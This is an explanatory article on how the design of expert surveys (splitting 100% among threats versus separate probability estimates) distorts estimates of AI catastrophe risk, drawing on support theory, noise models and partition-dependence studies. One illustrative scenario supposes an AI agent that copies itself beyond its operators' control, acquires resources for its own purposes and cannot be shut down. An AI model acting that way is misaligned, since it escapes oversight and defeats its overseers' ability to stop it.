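# How splitting a fixed 100% among AI threats changes expert risk estimates

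## Two ways to ask where AI risk comes from

Many numerical estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe, such as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future, come from surveys of experts. Because no such catastrophe has happened, researchers ask people who study AI how likely they think one is. Many also ask what would cause it. An AI system might pursue goals that its developers never intended (misaligned AI), people might deliberately use AI to do great harm (misuse), or AI might set off a war between states. Funders and governments care how experts rank these causes because the remedies differ. For example, a better training method does little to stop a terrorist group from misusing AI.

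Surveys ask experts where AI risk comes from in two main ways. In a **fixed-total allocation**, the expert divides 100% among the listed threats, so raising one threat's share lowers the share left for the others. With **separate estimates**, the expert gives a probability for each threat, and the answers don't have to add up to any particular total. The same expert can appear to hold quite different views depending on which format the survey uses.

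### One question in both formats

For the three threats above, a fixed-total question might read, "Suppose that AI has caused a catastrophe by 2100. Divide 100% among the possible primary causes: misaligned AI, misuse, war caused by AI, other." A version with separate estimates would read, "What is the probability that misaligned AI will contribute to a catastrophe by 2100?" and would repeat the question for misuse, war and any other cause.

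In 2020, 75 AI safety and governance researchers split 100% among six options for the source of an AI catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) instead had 272 experts judge 24 risks one by one.

The list of options is called the **partition** because it divides up the possibilities. Requiring a total of 100% makes sense only if the options are exclusive, meaning that no two can be true together, and exhaustive, meaning that at least one must be true. "Other" is the **catch-all**, which makes the list exhaustive. Leaving it out can make the total too low. A forum post, *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, added up forecasts for several named risks from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and got 14%. The site's forecast for a catastrophe of that size from any cause was higher. Unlisted causes could explain the gap, but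 so could the fact that different users answered the different questions.

The word "primary" in the fixed-total version makes the options exclusive, because a catastrophe can have several causes but, by stipulation, only one primary cause. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, used this approach in a survey answered by 241 AI language models. The prompt listed four causes, warned that they "can interact", and asked for the most important driver.

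The two formats also ask for different quantities. An answer to the fixed-total question is a **conditional share**: the probability that a given threat was the cause, supposing that a catastrophe has happened. A separate estimate is an absolute probability, with nothing supposed. To get from shares to absolute probabilities, one needs the expert's overall probability of catastrophe:

absolute probability of a threat = overall probability of catastrophe × conditional share

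An expert might put the overall probability of catastrophe at 10% and attribute 50% of that risk to misaligned AI, 25% to misuse, 15% to war and 10% to other causes. The absolute probabilities are then 5%, 2.5%, 1.5% and 1%. Without the overall figure, the shares don't show how large any risk is, because an expert who thinks catastrophe has a 1% chance could give the same split as one who thinks it has a 50% chance.

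For the same reason, a threat's share can fall even when its risk does not. Suppose the expert doubles the absolute probability for misaligned AI, from 5% to 10%, and leaves every other threat unchanged. The overall probability rises to 15%, and the share for misuse drops from 25% to about 17%, although the expert thinks misuse is as likely as before. A reader who compares only the shares from two years of such a survey could wrongly conclude that experts had become less worried about misuse.

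The proportion of respondents who pick a threat as the most likely cause also resembles a conditional share. Kauk asked each model for the overall probability first (the median was 10%) and then for a single cause, and 88% of answers named loss of control over AI. Multiplying the two to get an 8.8% risk from loss of control would be a mistake, because the 88% doesn't measure how much of the risk each model attributed to that cause. If every model had given loss of control a 40% share and each of the other three causes 20%, 100% of answers would have named loss of control.

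### When threats overlap

Separate estimates often add up to more than the overall probability. The sum should be larger when the threats overlap, but sometimes the excess is an error.

Imagine that a criminal group strips the safeguards from an AI agent and sets it to attack banks. The agent copies itself to machines that the group does not control, goes on acquiring money and computing power for purposes of its own, and nobody manages to shut it down. If this ends in catastrophe, misuse contributed and so did misaligned AI. An expert who answers the two questions separately ought to count the scenario both times. The rule for two events A and B is

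P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

and the last term is there because the simple sum includes the joint cases twice.

The expert with the 10% overall probability might attribute 2 of those 10 percentage points to catastrophes like the one just described. The expert would split those 2 points evenly between misaligned AI and misuse when asked for the primary cause, but would count the full 2 points under each when asked for separate estimates.

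| Threat | Conditional share | Absolute probability as primary cause | Separate estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 50% | 5% | 6% |
| Misuse | 25% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| War caused by AI | 15% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Other | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Sum | 100% | 10% | 12% |

The probability that misaligned AI or misuse plays a part is 6 + 3.5 − 2 = 7.5%, which equals the sum of the 5% and 2.5% in the middle column. The expert has made no mistake, even though the separate estimates sum to 12% and the overall probability is 10%.

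Risk categories in real surveys can overlap. Saeri and colleagues listed "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons & cyberattacks" among their 24 risks, and they note that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. Because of this overlap, adding up the 24 probabilities would not give the total risk from AI.

If a survey asks for separate estimates but not how much the threats overlap, one can infer only a range for the overall risk. The probability that at least one threat leads to catastrophe is at least the largest single estimate and at most the sum of the estimates. For the expert in the table, that range is 6% to 12%. If the list included a catch-all for other threats, an overall answer of 4% or 20% would contradict the separate estimates, however much the threats overlapped.

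If the options are worded to be exclusive and exhaustive, their probabilities have to sum to the overall probability. People's estimates often add up to more than that even then, a pattern psychologists call subadditivity. So when options can overlap and the separate estimates sum to 12% against an overall estimate of 10%, those numbers alone can't show whether the extra 2 points come from overlap or error. The survey has to ask about the overlap or word the options to rule it out. Requiring a fixed total removes the excess, but it introduces partition dependence, the tendency of answers to change with the list of options.

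### Why group medians do not add up

Surveys usually report the median answer for each option, which is the middle value when the answers are sorted. These medians may not sum to 100% even when every respondent's answers do.

Here are three invented respondents, each convinced of a different threat:

| | Misaligned AI | Misuse | War caused by AI | Other | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
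| Ben | 10% | 70% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Chloe | 10% | 10% | 70% | 10% | 100% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Mean | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% | 100% |

The medians sum to 40%. Medians can also sum to more than 100%. If three people split 100% among three options as 50/50/0, 50/0/50 and 0/50/50, every median is 50% and the sum is 150%. This happens because the middle respondent for one option is usually not the middle respondent for another, so the medians together don't represent any one person's answer. Rescaling Ana, Ben and Chloe's medians to sum to 100% would make things worse. It would give each option 25%, which would suggest that the group sees no difference between the threats, even though each member holds a strong view.

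*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar result from a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers. Respondents gave probabilities for five possible long-run effects of AI that could do every task better than people can. The medians were 20% for "extremely good", 27% for "on balance good", 16% for neutral, 10% for "on balance bad" and 2% for "extremely bad". These medians add up to only 75% although the five categories cover the whole scale, but the shortfall isn't evidence that anyone answered carelessly.

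Means add up, as the last row of the table shows, but only if each person's answers do. Averaging does not fix inconsistencies in individual answers. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* gives the example of a judge who assigns 60% to two events happening together but 0% to one of them happening at all, and the contradiction remains in the group average. A few extreme answers can also move a mean a long way.

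Converting shares into absolute probabilities requires multiplying each respondent's share by their own overall probability before any averaging. Suppose three experts put the overall probability at 2%, 10% and 50%, and the share for misaligned AI at 80%, 20% and 50%. Their absolute probabilities for misaligned AI are 1.6%, 2% and 25%, with a median of 2%. Multiplying the median overall probability (10%) by the median share (50%) gives 5%, more than twice as much.

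### Coherence, calibration and the Brier score

So far the only standard for answers has been **coherence**, which means that the probabilities fit together according to the rules of probability. **Calibration** is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time.

Estimates can be coherent, in the sense of adding up to 100%, without being well informed. An expert who gives 97% to war and 1% to each of the other options is coherent but may know nothing about the subject. *Metaculus introduces multiple choice questions* describes a button that lets a user whose answers total 98.5% spread the remaining 1.5% across the options in proportion, without learning anything new about the world. Totals of 100% are therefore not evidence that a fixed-total survey produced good estimates,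 since respondents had no other choice.

Incoherent answers can still be calibrated. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, proves this with a small counterexample, adapted here to weather. In a city where it rains on half the days, a forecaster always knows whether it will rain and gives the chance of rain as 0% or 100% accordingly. Asked for the chance of a *dry* day, the same forecaster always says 50%. Both sets of answers match the frequencies, but on any single day the two answers sum to 50% or 150% instead of 100%.

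Kato shows that calibrated answers must also be coherent *on average*, as in the weather case, where the sums of 50% and 150% average out to 100%. Answers that are incoherent on average are therefore miscalibrated. Kato cites an audit of a commercial AI system that returned probabilities for three mutually exclusive labels, one at a time. The probabilities summed to 114% on average. At most one label can be correct in each case, so at least some of the probabilities were too high. Answers that pass every such check may still be miscalibrated.

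When the outcomes are available, researchers can score the answers directly. The usual measure comes from a meteorologist, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. For *n* questions, each with exclusive and exhaustive options, the **Brier score** is

B = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢⱼ − oᵢⱼ)²

where fᵢⱼ is the probability that the forecaster gave to option *j* of question *i*, and oᵢⱼ is 1 if that option came true and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. If the expert from the earlier example gave 50/25/15/10 and misaligned AI turned out to be the cause, the score would be 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0225 + 0.01 = 0.345. Had the cause been misuse, it would have been 0.845. An even split of 25% each scores 0.75 whatever happens.

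The Brier score rewards forecasters for telling cases apart as well as for calibration. In Brier's example of ten daily forecasts, it rained on three days. A forecaster who said 30% every day would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.42. The actual forecasts, which varied from day to day, earned a better score of 0.19. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that when calibration is the measure and "yes" is rare, repeating the base rate can look better than a real attempt to tell the cases apart.

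### Why nobody can score the catastrophe forecasts

None of this arithmetic applies directly to AI catastrophe. Lohn (2026) writes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that there is no history of repeated events to draw on, and that most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance rather than randomness. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive also lack resolved cases to calibrate against. Saeri and colleagues therefore describe their percentages as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

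Waiting until 2100 would reveal little about which estimates are more accurate. If no catastrophe has happened by then, an expert who said 1% will score better than one who said 10%, but a single outcome that both considered likely is weak evidence for choosing between them. Conditional shares are even harder to check because they can be scored only if the catastrophe happens, and there may be no survivors to score them.

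*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a forecasting tournament on existential risk whose organizers also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts. These predictions can be scored immediately, but the scores measure how well participants know each other's opinions, which may all be wrong.

This leaves two indirect kinds of evidence about the formats. One can come from experiments that use both formats to ask people questions with known answers, then compare the scores. Applying the results to AI requires assuming that the format affects answers about AI in the same way as answers about, say, sports results. This is a weaker assumption than expecting forecasters' skill to carry over, and Sarma and colleagues caution that good calibration in one domain does not guarantee it in another.

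Researchers can test whether experts' risk estimates are consistent without knowing any outcomes. They can ask the same experts for the overall probability, the conditional shares and the separate estimates, then check whether the three agree after accounting for overlap. Suppose a panel's average estimates for exclusive and exhaustive causes sum to 14%, and its average overall probability is 10%. Those averages cannot all be right, but the test does not show whether the panel overestimated the individual causes or underestimated the overall risk.

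## Why separate estimates add up to too much

Subadditivity is the excess that remains even when the options are exclusive. The standard explanation comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler in *Support Theory* (1994). A later, rival explanation attributes the excess to random error alone. The two explanations have different consequences for a survey that lists many AI threats.

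### Support theory

In probability theory, an event has the same probability no matter how it is described. Tversky and Koehler proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so they can give different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event. "Death in an accident" covers the same deaths as "death in a car crash, a fall, a fire or any other accident", but the longer wording brings more ways of dying to mind.

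Each description A has some **support**, written s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. When someone judges A against B, and exactly one of them is true, the judged probability of A is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose an expert knows that either misaligned AI or misuse caused a catastrophe. If misaligned AI has support 3 and misuse has support 1, the expert will answer 3/(3 + 1) = 75% when asked about misaligned AI and 25% when asked about misuse. With only two options, the formula always gives estimates that add up to 100%.

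Separate estimates add up to too much because of **unpacking**, which means replacing a general description with a list of its components. Unpacking can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, and it draws attention to the ones they already had in mind. Both effects raise support for the event described. The judged probability of an event should therefore rise when a survey unpacks it and fall when the survey unpacks the alternative.

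In 1997 Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky extended the theory to distinguish two steps. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, write the extended version as follows, where A is a general description of the same event as "A₁ or A₂":

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

If A is "misuse of AI", the left-hand step compares that phrase with "misuse of AI by a government or by anyone else", still asked as one question. The right-hand step compares this longer question with two separate questions, one about governments and one about everyone else. Support can rise at both steps, so a survey that collects separate estimates can include both increases.

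### How three threats reach 123%

Suppose a catastrophe has happened, and its primary cause must have been misaligned AI, misuse or war, with supports of 3, 2 and 1. An expert who considers all three together would give them probabilities of 50%, 33% and 17%.

Now the survey asks about each threat separately. The alternative to misaligned AI is just "something else", and the expert doesn't think through what that includes. Suppose this vagueness cuts the support for the alternatives to 70% of what it would be if the survey named them.

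| Threat | Support | Support for the other two | After the cut to 70% | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 3/5.1 = 59% |
| Misuse | 2 | 4 | 2.8 | 2/4.8 = 42% |
| War caused by AI | 1 | 5 | 3.5 | 1/4.5 = 22% |
| Sum | | | | 123% |

All three answers are too high because only one threat is named each time, and the other two are left in an unspecified remainder.

The 70% need not be the same for every threat. Brenner and Koehler describe a model from 1997 in which the weight on the remainder falls as the named possibility gets stronger:

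w = 1 − β × s(A)

The idea is that someone considering a threat with strong evidence looks less carefully at the others. With β = 0.1, the weights for the three threats are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the answers sum to 115%. Doubling the evidence for every threat, to supports of 6, 4 and 2, leaves the coherent answers at 50%, 33% and 17%, but it lowers the weights to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and raises the sum to 137%.

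In one experiment, participants read about a murder with five possible suspects and judged the probability that each was guilty. The probabilities added up to more when the description included more incriminating information about all five. If AI experts behave the same way, a decade of new research on every threat could raise the sum of their separate estimates even if the relative strength of the evidence for each threat stayed the same.

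### Doctors, search planners and traders

Tversky and Koehler asked people about causes of death. *Cognition in the woods* (Hill, 2012) reports that people rated death from heart disease, cancer or other natural causes as significantly more likely than death from any natural cause. One might hope that experts would do better, since most people have no professional reason to think about mortality statistics.

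In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack to 52 physicians at Tel Aviv University. They randomly assigned each physician to judge the probability of one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
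| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Sum | 164% |

Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the sum should be 100%. The averages are imprecise because about 13 physicians estimated each outcome, but the 95% confidence interval for the sum, 134% to 194%, is entirely above 100%. All four averages also exceeded the frequencies in the medical literature, so the estimates were too high individually as well as inconsistent with one another.

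Redelmeier and colleagues conclude that naming one of the four outcomes drew attention to it. The physicians probably hadn't forgotten any of the outcomes, because they are periods on a single timeline, and a physician knows that a patient might survive for five years.

Redelmeier and colleagues grant that the total may have been too high partly because the physicians took the question as a hint that the outcome was likely. But the physicians knew that other physicians were judging different outcomes. And if people generally overrate whatever outcome a question names, they should also do so when there are only two options. The researchers tested this by giving the same case to 149 medical students. Half judged the probability that the patient would survive the hospital stay, which they put at 78% on average. The other half judged the probability that he would die during it, which they put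 at 21% on average, so the two averages added up to 99%.

Unpacking changes people's answers even when the answers must have a fixed total. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 59 junior doctors at Stanford the case of a young woman with abdominal pain and told them all that their probabilities should add to 100%. One group saw two diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. The other group's list had three more diagnoses. Those three plus "none of the above" covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list, yet they received 69%. The extra probability came from the two diagnoses on both lists. One of these, gastroenteritis, fell from 31% to 16%.

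Unpacking can also change people's decisions. Another 148 medical students read about a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache, and decided whether to order a brain scan. The scan was ordered by 20% of students when the case notes listed only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, and by 32% when the notes also listed four more serious possibilities.

Hill studied people who plan searches for lost hikers and hunters. These planners divide a map into segments and estimate the probability that the missing person is in each one, or in the "rest of the world" outside the search area. This last category works like the catch-all in an AI survey, and underrating it can slow a search. In earlier work, Hill had found that searches were most often slow because the person had left the area and the planners were late to extend it.

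At a search-and-rescue conference, Hill gave 32 experienced men a fictional case about a deer hunter. Each man judged how likely it was that the hunter was inside or outside the search area, considered either five segments of the area or five routes out of it, and then judged again. The average probability for "outside" rose from 19% to 22% among those who considered the routes and fell from 16% to 14% among those who considered the segments. Most of the men also gave the five parts a higher total probability than they had given the whole.

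The shift was small, and only 11 of the 32 men raised their estimate for the possibility they had unpacked. Some may have repeated their first answer to look consistent, since they gave both answers in one interview. Highly experienced planners were no less prone to the effect.

Options traders work with probabilities every day and lose money when they get them wrong. Fox, Rogers and Tversky (1996), in *Options Traders Exhibit Subadditive Decision Weights*, asked professional traders to price bets. When the chances were known, the traders' prices equaled the expected value (the payoff times its probability). When the payoff depended on future stock prices, the traders had to judge the chances themselves, and their prices violated expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. An event affected the price more when it made an impossible payoff possible than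 when it made a possible payoff somewhat more likely. The traders could do the arithmetic when they knew the chances, so the problem lay in how they judged probabilities. Fox and colleagues attribute the pattern to subadditive judgments of probability. A trader who prices this way may pay more for several bets on narrow ranges of a stock's price than for one bet that covers them all.

Doctors and traders give subadditive estimates even though they eventually find out what happened to their patients and trades. Experts on AI catastrophe have never had that feedback, so it would be surprising if their estimates were less subadditive.

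### When more detail lowers an estimate

Support theory doesn't always correctly predict how people answer single questions. Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted in three experiments that a longer description would raise the probability people gave, but found the effect in only two. In one of these, people thought "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" was a more likely cause of death than "homicide". In the other, they gave a higher probability to a trial ending in "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" than to its not ending in a guilty verdict. Many of them had probably not thought of a hung jury.

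Some descriptions have the opposite effect. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, gave 162 students short stories such as one about Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. How likely is it that Sarah hates some types of pets? Some students saw that question. Others saw "tarantulas or some other types of pets", a typical example of what a child might hate, or "horses or some other types of pets", an untypical one. Across the stories, the average answers were:

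- 56.2% with no example
- 57.3% with a typical example
- 44.6% with an untypical example

All the wordings cover the same possibilities, so the answers should have been equal. Typical examples made no clear difference, but untypical ones lowered the estimate by nearly 12 points. Two other groups memorized a word list that included "horses" or "tarantulas" before answering the plain question, and both averaged about 55%. An untypical example therefore lowered the estimate only when it was part of the question, not when people merely had it in mind.

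The researchers propose that people already think of typical cases when they read a general description, so naming one adds little. Naming an atypical case lowers the estimate if people average the support for the examples instead of adding it. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, also found that naming typical examples had no effect and naming atypical ones lowered estimates. They conclude that support theory in its existing form cannot explain this pattern.

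An AI survey that explains its terms with an example could lower experts' estimates if they find the example far-fetched. A question about "catastrophe from misuse of AI, such as a forged video that starts a bank run, or from any other misuse" might get lower answers than one with no example if experts think such a bank run is unlikely.

These results concern the left-hand step of the 1997 extension, where a longer question still gets a single estimate, so separate estimates for the parts may still add up to too much.

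Separate estimates for two options do not always add up to 100%. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the sums fell below 100%, and in their own experiments they found sums both above and below it. Support theory's formula allows neither result, and they propose an extension that allows both.

### Random error as a rival explanation

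Costello and Watts (2012) argue in *Surprisingly Rational* that people follow the rules of probability but make random mistakes when they consult their memory. In their model, these mistakes don't cancel out, even in a large group.

Imagine someone who estimates how often it rains by recalling 100 days, 20 of which were rainy. Each time the person checks a day, there is a 10% chance of misreading it, so that a wet day counts as dry or a dry day as wet. On average, 18 of the 20 wet days count as wet, and so do 8 of the 80 dry days. The estimate is 26% instead of 20%. There are more dry days to misread than wet ones, so the mistakes push the estimate up. If d is the chance of a misreading and P is the probability that a perfect memory would give, then

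average estimate = P + d − 2dP

Estimates are too high for probabilities below 50%, too low for those above 50%, and correct at 50%. The estimates for two options that cover every possibility still add up to 100%, because one is too high by as much as the other is too low. In the example, the estimate for a dry day is 74%.

For a larger number of exclusive parts, the errors accumulate. If *n* parts make up a whole, their average estimates sum to

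(average estimate for the whole) + (n − 1) × d

Suppose the person divides rainy days into five kinds that don't overlap, each with a true frequency of 4%. The average estimate for each kind is 13.2%, so the five add up to 66%, 40 percentage points more than the 26% estimate for rain as a whole. This gap appears even though the person in this model doesn't forget any possibility or pay special attention to one.

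Costello and Watts tested the model by looking for combinations of answers in which the errors should cancel. One comes from rearranging the rule for overlapping events:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

In Costello and Watts's model, each of the four estimates contains the error d. Two estimates are added and two subtracted, so the errors cancel and the average should be zero even though each estimate is biased. They asked 83 people to rate 12 pairs of weather conditions in Ireland, such as "cloudy" and "cold", on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 0.66. In about half the cases, the same people rated "cloudy *and* cold", or a similar pair, as more likely than one of the two conditions alone, which is impossible. Costello and Watts argue that if people relied on rules of thumb instead of probability theory, there would be no reason for their biases to cancel so closely.

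The second experiment fits less well than its summary suggests. With 66 people and nine pairs, the same expression averaged −3.90, and another that should also equal zero averaged 3.82. Costello and Watts pool the two and report −0.01, which is close to zero only because the two deviations cancel. If the 594 values of each expression are treated as independent, both averages are more than three standard errors from zero, though the real uncertainty is larger because each person contributed several values.

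They also made a more distinctive prediction, that the errors would leave exactly one d in four other expressions and 2d in two more. The averages for the first four were close together, and the averages for the other two were about twice as high. This is good evidence that something like d affects the estimates, and support theory has no obvious explanation for the pattern.

### Telling the two explanations apart

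Both explanations can produce the 123% total in the earlier example, but they distribute the excess differently. In the noise model, three options sum to 123% when d is about 23%.

| Threat | Coherent share | Support theory | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 50% | 59% | 50% |
| Misuse | 33% | 42% | 41% |
| War caused by AI | 17% | 22% | 32% |
| Sum | 100% | 123% | 123% |

Noise nearly doubles the estimate for the weakest threat but does not change the estimate for the leading one. In support theory, the cut to 70% adds the most percentage points to the leading threat's estimate. An experiment that asks people questions with known probabilities could test which pattern their answers follow.

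The Tel Aviv physicians' estimates already allow a version of this test. In the noise model, no average estimate can be lower than d, because even an event that never happens gets an estimate of d. The physicians gave an average of 14% to death in hospital, so their d can be at most 14%. Their estimates for four exclusive outcomes that cover everything should therefore sum to 100% + 2d, or at most 128%. The actual sum was 164%, and even the bottom of its confidence interval was 134%. The groups were small, and a more flexible model could give each question its own error rate, but the simple model's maximum is well below the observed sum.

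Rewording a single question is another way to test the noise model against support theory. In the noise model as it stands, "homicide" and "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" are one event with one frequency in memory, so the average answer should be the same. Support theory implies a higher answer for the longer wording. People gave higher answers to the longer wording in the homicide and trial experiments, but naming untypical examples lowered their answers, which contradicts support theory. The noise model explains neither result, nor why more students ordered a brain scan when more diagnoses were named.

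In the murder experiment, stronger evidence about every suspect increased the sum of the probabilities. Noise would produce this only if the extra information made people's memory less reliable, which seems backward.

The noise model implies that people whose answers vary more should have larger sums. Costello and Watts found that participants with a higher estimated d made more errors of the "cloudy and cold" kind (a correlation of 0.57). But they calculated d from the same answers that contained the errors, so some of the correlation comes from the calculation itself. Asking each person every question twice, some weeks apart, would give a separate measure of that person's noise.

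Random error probably contributes to the excess, especially for small probabilities, but it can't be the whole explanation. Wording and attention matter as well.

### What this means for a long list of threats

Noise would be a serious problem for a survey with many unlikely threats. If 24 mutually exclusive threats had true probabilities that summed to 10%, and d were only 1%, the experts' average overall estimate would be 10.8%, but their average estimates for the separate threats would sum to 33.8%. Splitting one threat into two would add another percentage point to that sum, even though the actual risk would be the same.

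The small risks would also look too similar to the large ones. A threat with a true probability of 5% would get an average estimate of 5.9%, and one with a true probability of 0.1% would get 1.1%. The first is 50 times as likely as the second but would appear only about five times as likely. The threats would still be ranked correctly on average, but a funder who divided money in proportion to the estimates would spend far too much on the remote ones. A larger panel would not fix this, because the error is in the average itself.

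Support theory predicts a much smaller excess when the survey asks for absolute probabilities than when it asks for conditional shares. The 123% came from conditional shares, where the remainder consisted entirely of other threats, which the expert could neglect. With absolute probabilities, most of the remainder is the possibility that no catastrophe happens, which experts are unlikely to overlook. If the threats keep their supports of 3, 2 and 1 and "no catastrophe" has a support of 54, the coherent overall probability is 10%. If vagueness reduces the support for the other threats to 70% of its full value but leaves "no catastrophe" at 54, the separate estimates are 5.1%, 3.4% and 1.7%. They sum to 10.2%, very close to the coherent 10%.

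In this case, the mistake is almost entirely in the overall estimate, because "any catastrophe caused by AI" is a vague description of three threats. If the vagueness cuts their combined support from 6 to 4.2, the expert's overall estimate is 4.2/58.2 = 7.2%, which is 3 points below the sum of the separate estimates.

With noise of 1%, the same three threats would sum to 12.8% against an overall estimate of 10.8%. In the survey results alone, this gap would look much like one caused by vague wording, but here the separate estimates contain most of the error. Scaling them down to match the overall figure would be roughly right if noise caused the gap, but would make good estimates inaccurate if vague wording caused it.

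Researchers can find out which problem a survey has by asking a random half of the experts for the probability of "any catastrophe caused by AI" and the other half for the probability of "a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, misuse, war or anything else to do with AI". If the longer wording gets higher answers, experts given the shorter wording were overlooking some threats. If both wordings get the same answers and the separate estimates still add up to more, the vague wording of the overall question is probably not the cause. The listed examples should be typical, because untypical examples affected the estimates about Sarah's pets.

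The level of detail also affects comparisons between threats. If a survey asks one question about war and five about different kinds of misuse, the five misuse estimates will probably add up to more than the estimate from a single question about misuse, for both of the reasons above. Misuse would then look worse relative to war because the survey divided it more finely. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of specificity, and the same advice applies to lists of AI threats.

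## Why a fixed total pulls answers toward equal shares

A fixed-total allocation rules out sums like the Tel Aviv physicians' 164%, but the list of options still affects the answers. If a survey splits one threat into several options, that threat's combined share tends to rise, and the other threats' shares fall by the same amount. If a survey leaves a threat off the list, its probability should move to the catch-all option, but much of it goes to the threats still listed.

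### The car that won't start

Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to organize the ways a system can fail. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a fault tree for a car that won't start, with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". They asked people to imagine 100 such failures and say how many belonged to each branch. Other groups did the same task with a "pruned" tree, without three of the named branches.

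These are the average answers from students:

| Branch | Full tree | First pruned tree | Second pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Vandalism | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| *What "all other" should have received* | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

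The first pruned tree omitted the branches for starting, ignition and vandalism. Leaving these problems off the diagram didn't make them less common, so they belonged under "all other problems", which should have received 7.8 + 19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1 = 46.8%. The students gave it 14%. Only about 6 of the 39 points from the omitted branches moved to "all other problems", and the rest went to the three remaining named branches.

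The researchers repeated the test with experienced car mechanics. The mechanics did better than the students, but their estimate for the catch-all category still rose only about half as much as it should have. Although they had presumably all repaired a starter, many still gave too little weight to failures that the tree didn't name.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch to be more important when it was presented as two branches. Adding more detail to the tree had only small effects. So the number of branches seems to matter more than the amount of detail in each.

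The experiment shows that people can leave out a large share of the possibilities without noticing. In an AI survey, a small share for "other" is therefore weak evidence that the list covers most of the risk. The experiment doesn't show which tree gave the most accurate answers, because it compares groups with each other.

### Forgetting, ambiguity and trust in the list

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people neglect the catch-all. The first is availability. People judge likelihood by how easily examples come to mind, and a missing branch brings none. The second is ambiguity. A failure caused by leaving the headlights on overnight could count as a battery problem or as "other", and people shown a pruned tree may interpret the remaining labels more broadly. The third is credibility. People may assume that whoever drew the tree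 knew about cars and listed the main causes, so not much can be left over. To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied the cover story's credibility and, separately, observed people thinking up causes of a fault.

These explanations call for different remedies in an AI survey. If experts forget unlisted threats, reminding them would help, and if the labels are ambiguous, definitions would help. Trust in the list is harder to address because it can be reasonable. If specialists spent months compiling a list of threats, a threat's absence from it is some evidence that the threat is minor. But when experts reason this way, the survey's results partly reflect what its designers already believed.

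### Equal shares as a starting point

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen proposed another explanation in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). They suggest that people given a list of k options start by assigning each one a probability of 1/k. This equal split is the **ignorance prior**, the answer that someone with no relevant knowledge might give. People then adjust the shares to fit what they know, but they adjust too little. A different list gives them a different starting point, so their final estimates depend on how the options are divided, an effect called **partition dependence**.

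With four options, an expert would start at 25% each. The expert thinks misaligned AI is the most likely cause, raises it to 40%, lowers the others to keep the total at 100%, and stops there, although a fresh look at the evidence would have led to 50%. With ten options, the same expert would start at 10% each and would probably stop even further below 50%.

Fox and Clemen report five studies:

- Study 1 and Study 2 showed partition dependence for distinct events and for continuous quantities, where the options are ranges of numbers.
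- Study 3 and Study 4 showed that the bias was smaller when people knew more about the subject.
- Study 5 found the bias among top experts in decision analysis, a field in which helping others to state their probabilities is part of the job.

The result for continuous quantities is hard to explain by forgetting or ambiguity. Suppose a survey asks when AI will first do every job better than people, and the options are "before 2035", "2035 to 2050" and "after 2050". Another version splits the last option into "2051 to 2075", "2076 to 2100" and "after 2100". Respondents to the first version know that the years after 2075 exist, and the boundaries are clear. If the dates after 2050 still get a higher total in the second version, the number of options is the more likely reason. Fox and Clemen conclude that availability, ambiguity and respondents' guesses about what the researcher wants cannot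 fully account for partition dependence.

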